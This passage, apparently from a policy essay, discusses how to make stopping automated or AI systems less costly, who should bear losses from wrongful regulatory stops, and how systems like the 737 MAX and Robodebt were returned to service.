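Preparation can also make it easier to stop such systems in time. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to keep a minimum service going without AI. A stop would then do less harm, so ordering one would require less proof. He would also delay some actions that can't be undone, such as large transfers and deletions, so that less harm occurs before anyone steps in.

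### Who pays, and when the system restarts

In an American lawsuit, a private party who obtains a preliminary injunction must usually post a bond, which compensates the other side if the order turns out to be wrong. The federal government is exempt, so when one of its regulators wrongly obtains an injunction against a company, the company and its customers usually bear the loss.

Full compensation would be fairer to the company but would give the largest organizations the most protection. At its average rate of profit in India, Jane Street would have made roughly 7 billion rupees during its 15-day ban. An agency facing that bill might prefer to wait for more evidence, while it could afford to compensate a little-known broker if it made a mistake. A sensible compromise would have the government pay direct losses only when officials had no reasonable grounds for the stop or continued it after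 those grounds had disappeared. Customers would still usually go uncompensated, which is another reason to require a backup service.

Aviation has the clearest rules for returning a stopped system to service. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, it set no date for the plane's return and did not require the accident investigations to finish first. It lifted the order in November 2020, after 20 months, but each plane still needed specified corrections before it could fly. The return also required new pilot training and a new review of the design.

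Those conditions addressed what had caused the crashes. When Human Services restarted Robodebt's online system after the 2017 pause, it had worked on the rollout problems, but the software still averaged people's incomes.
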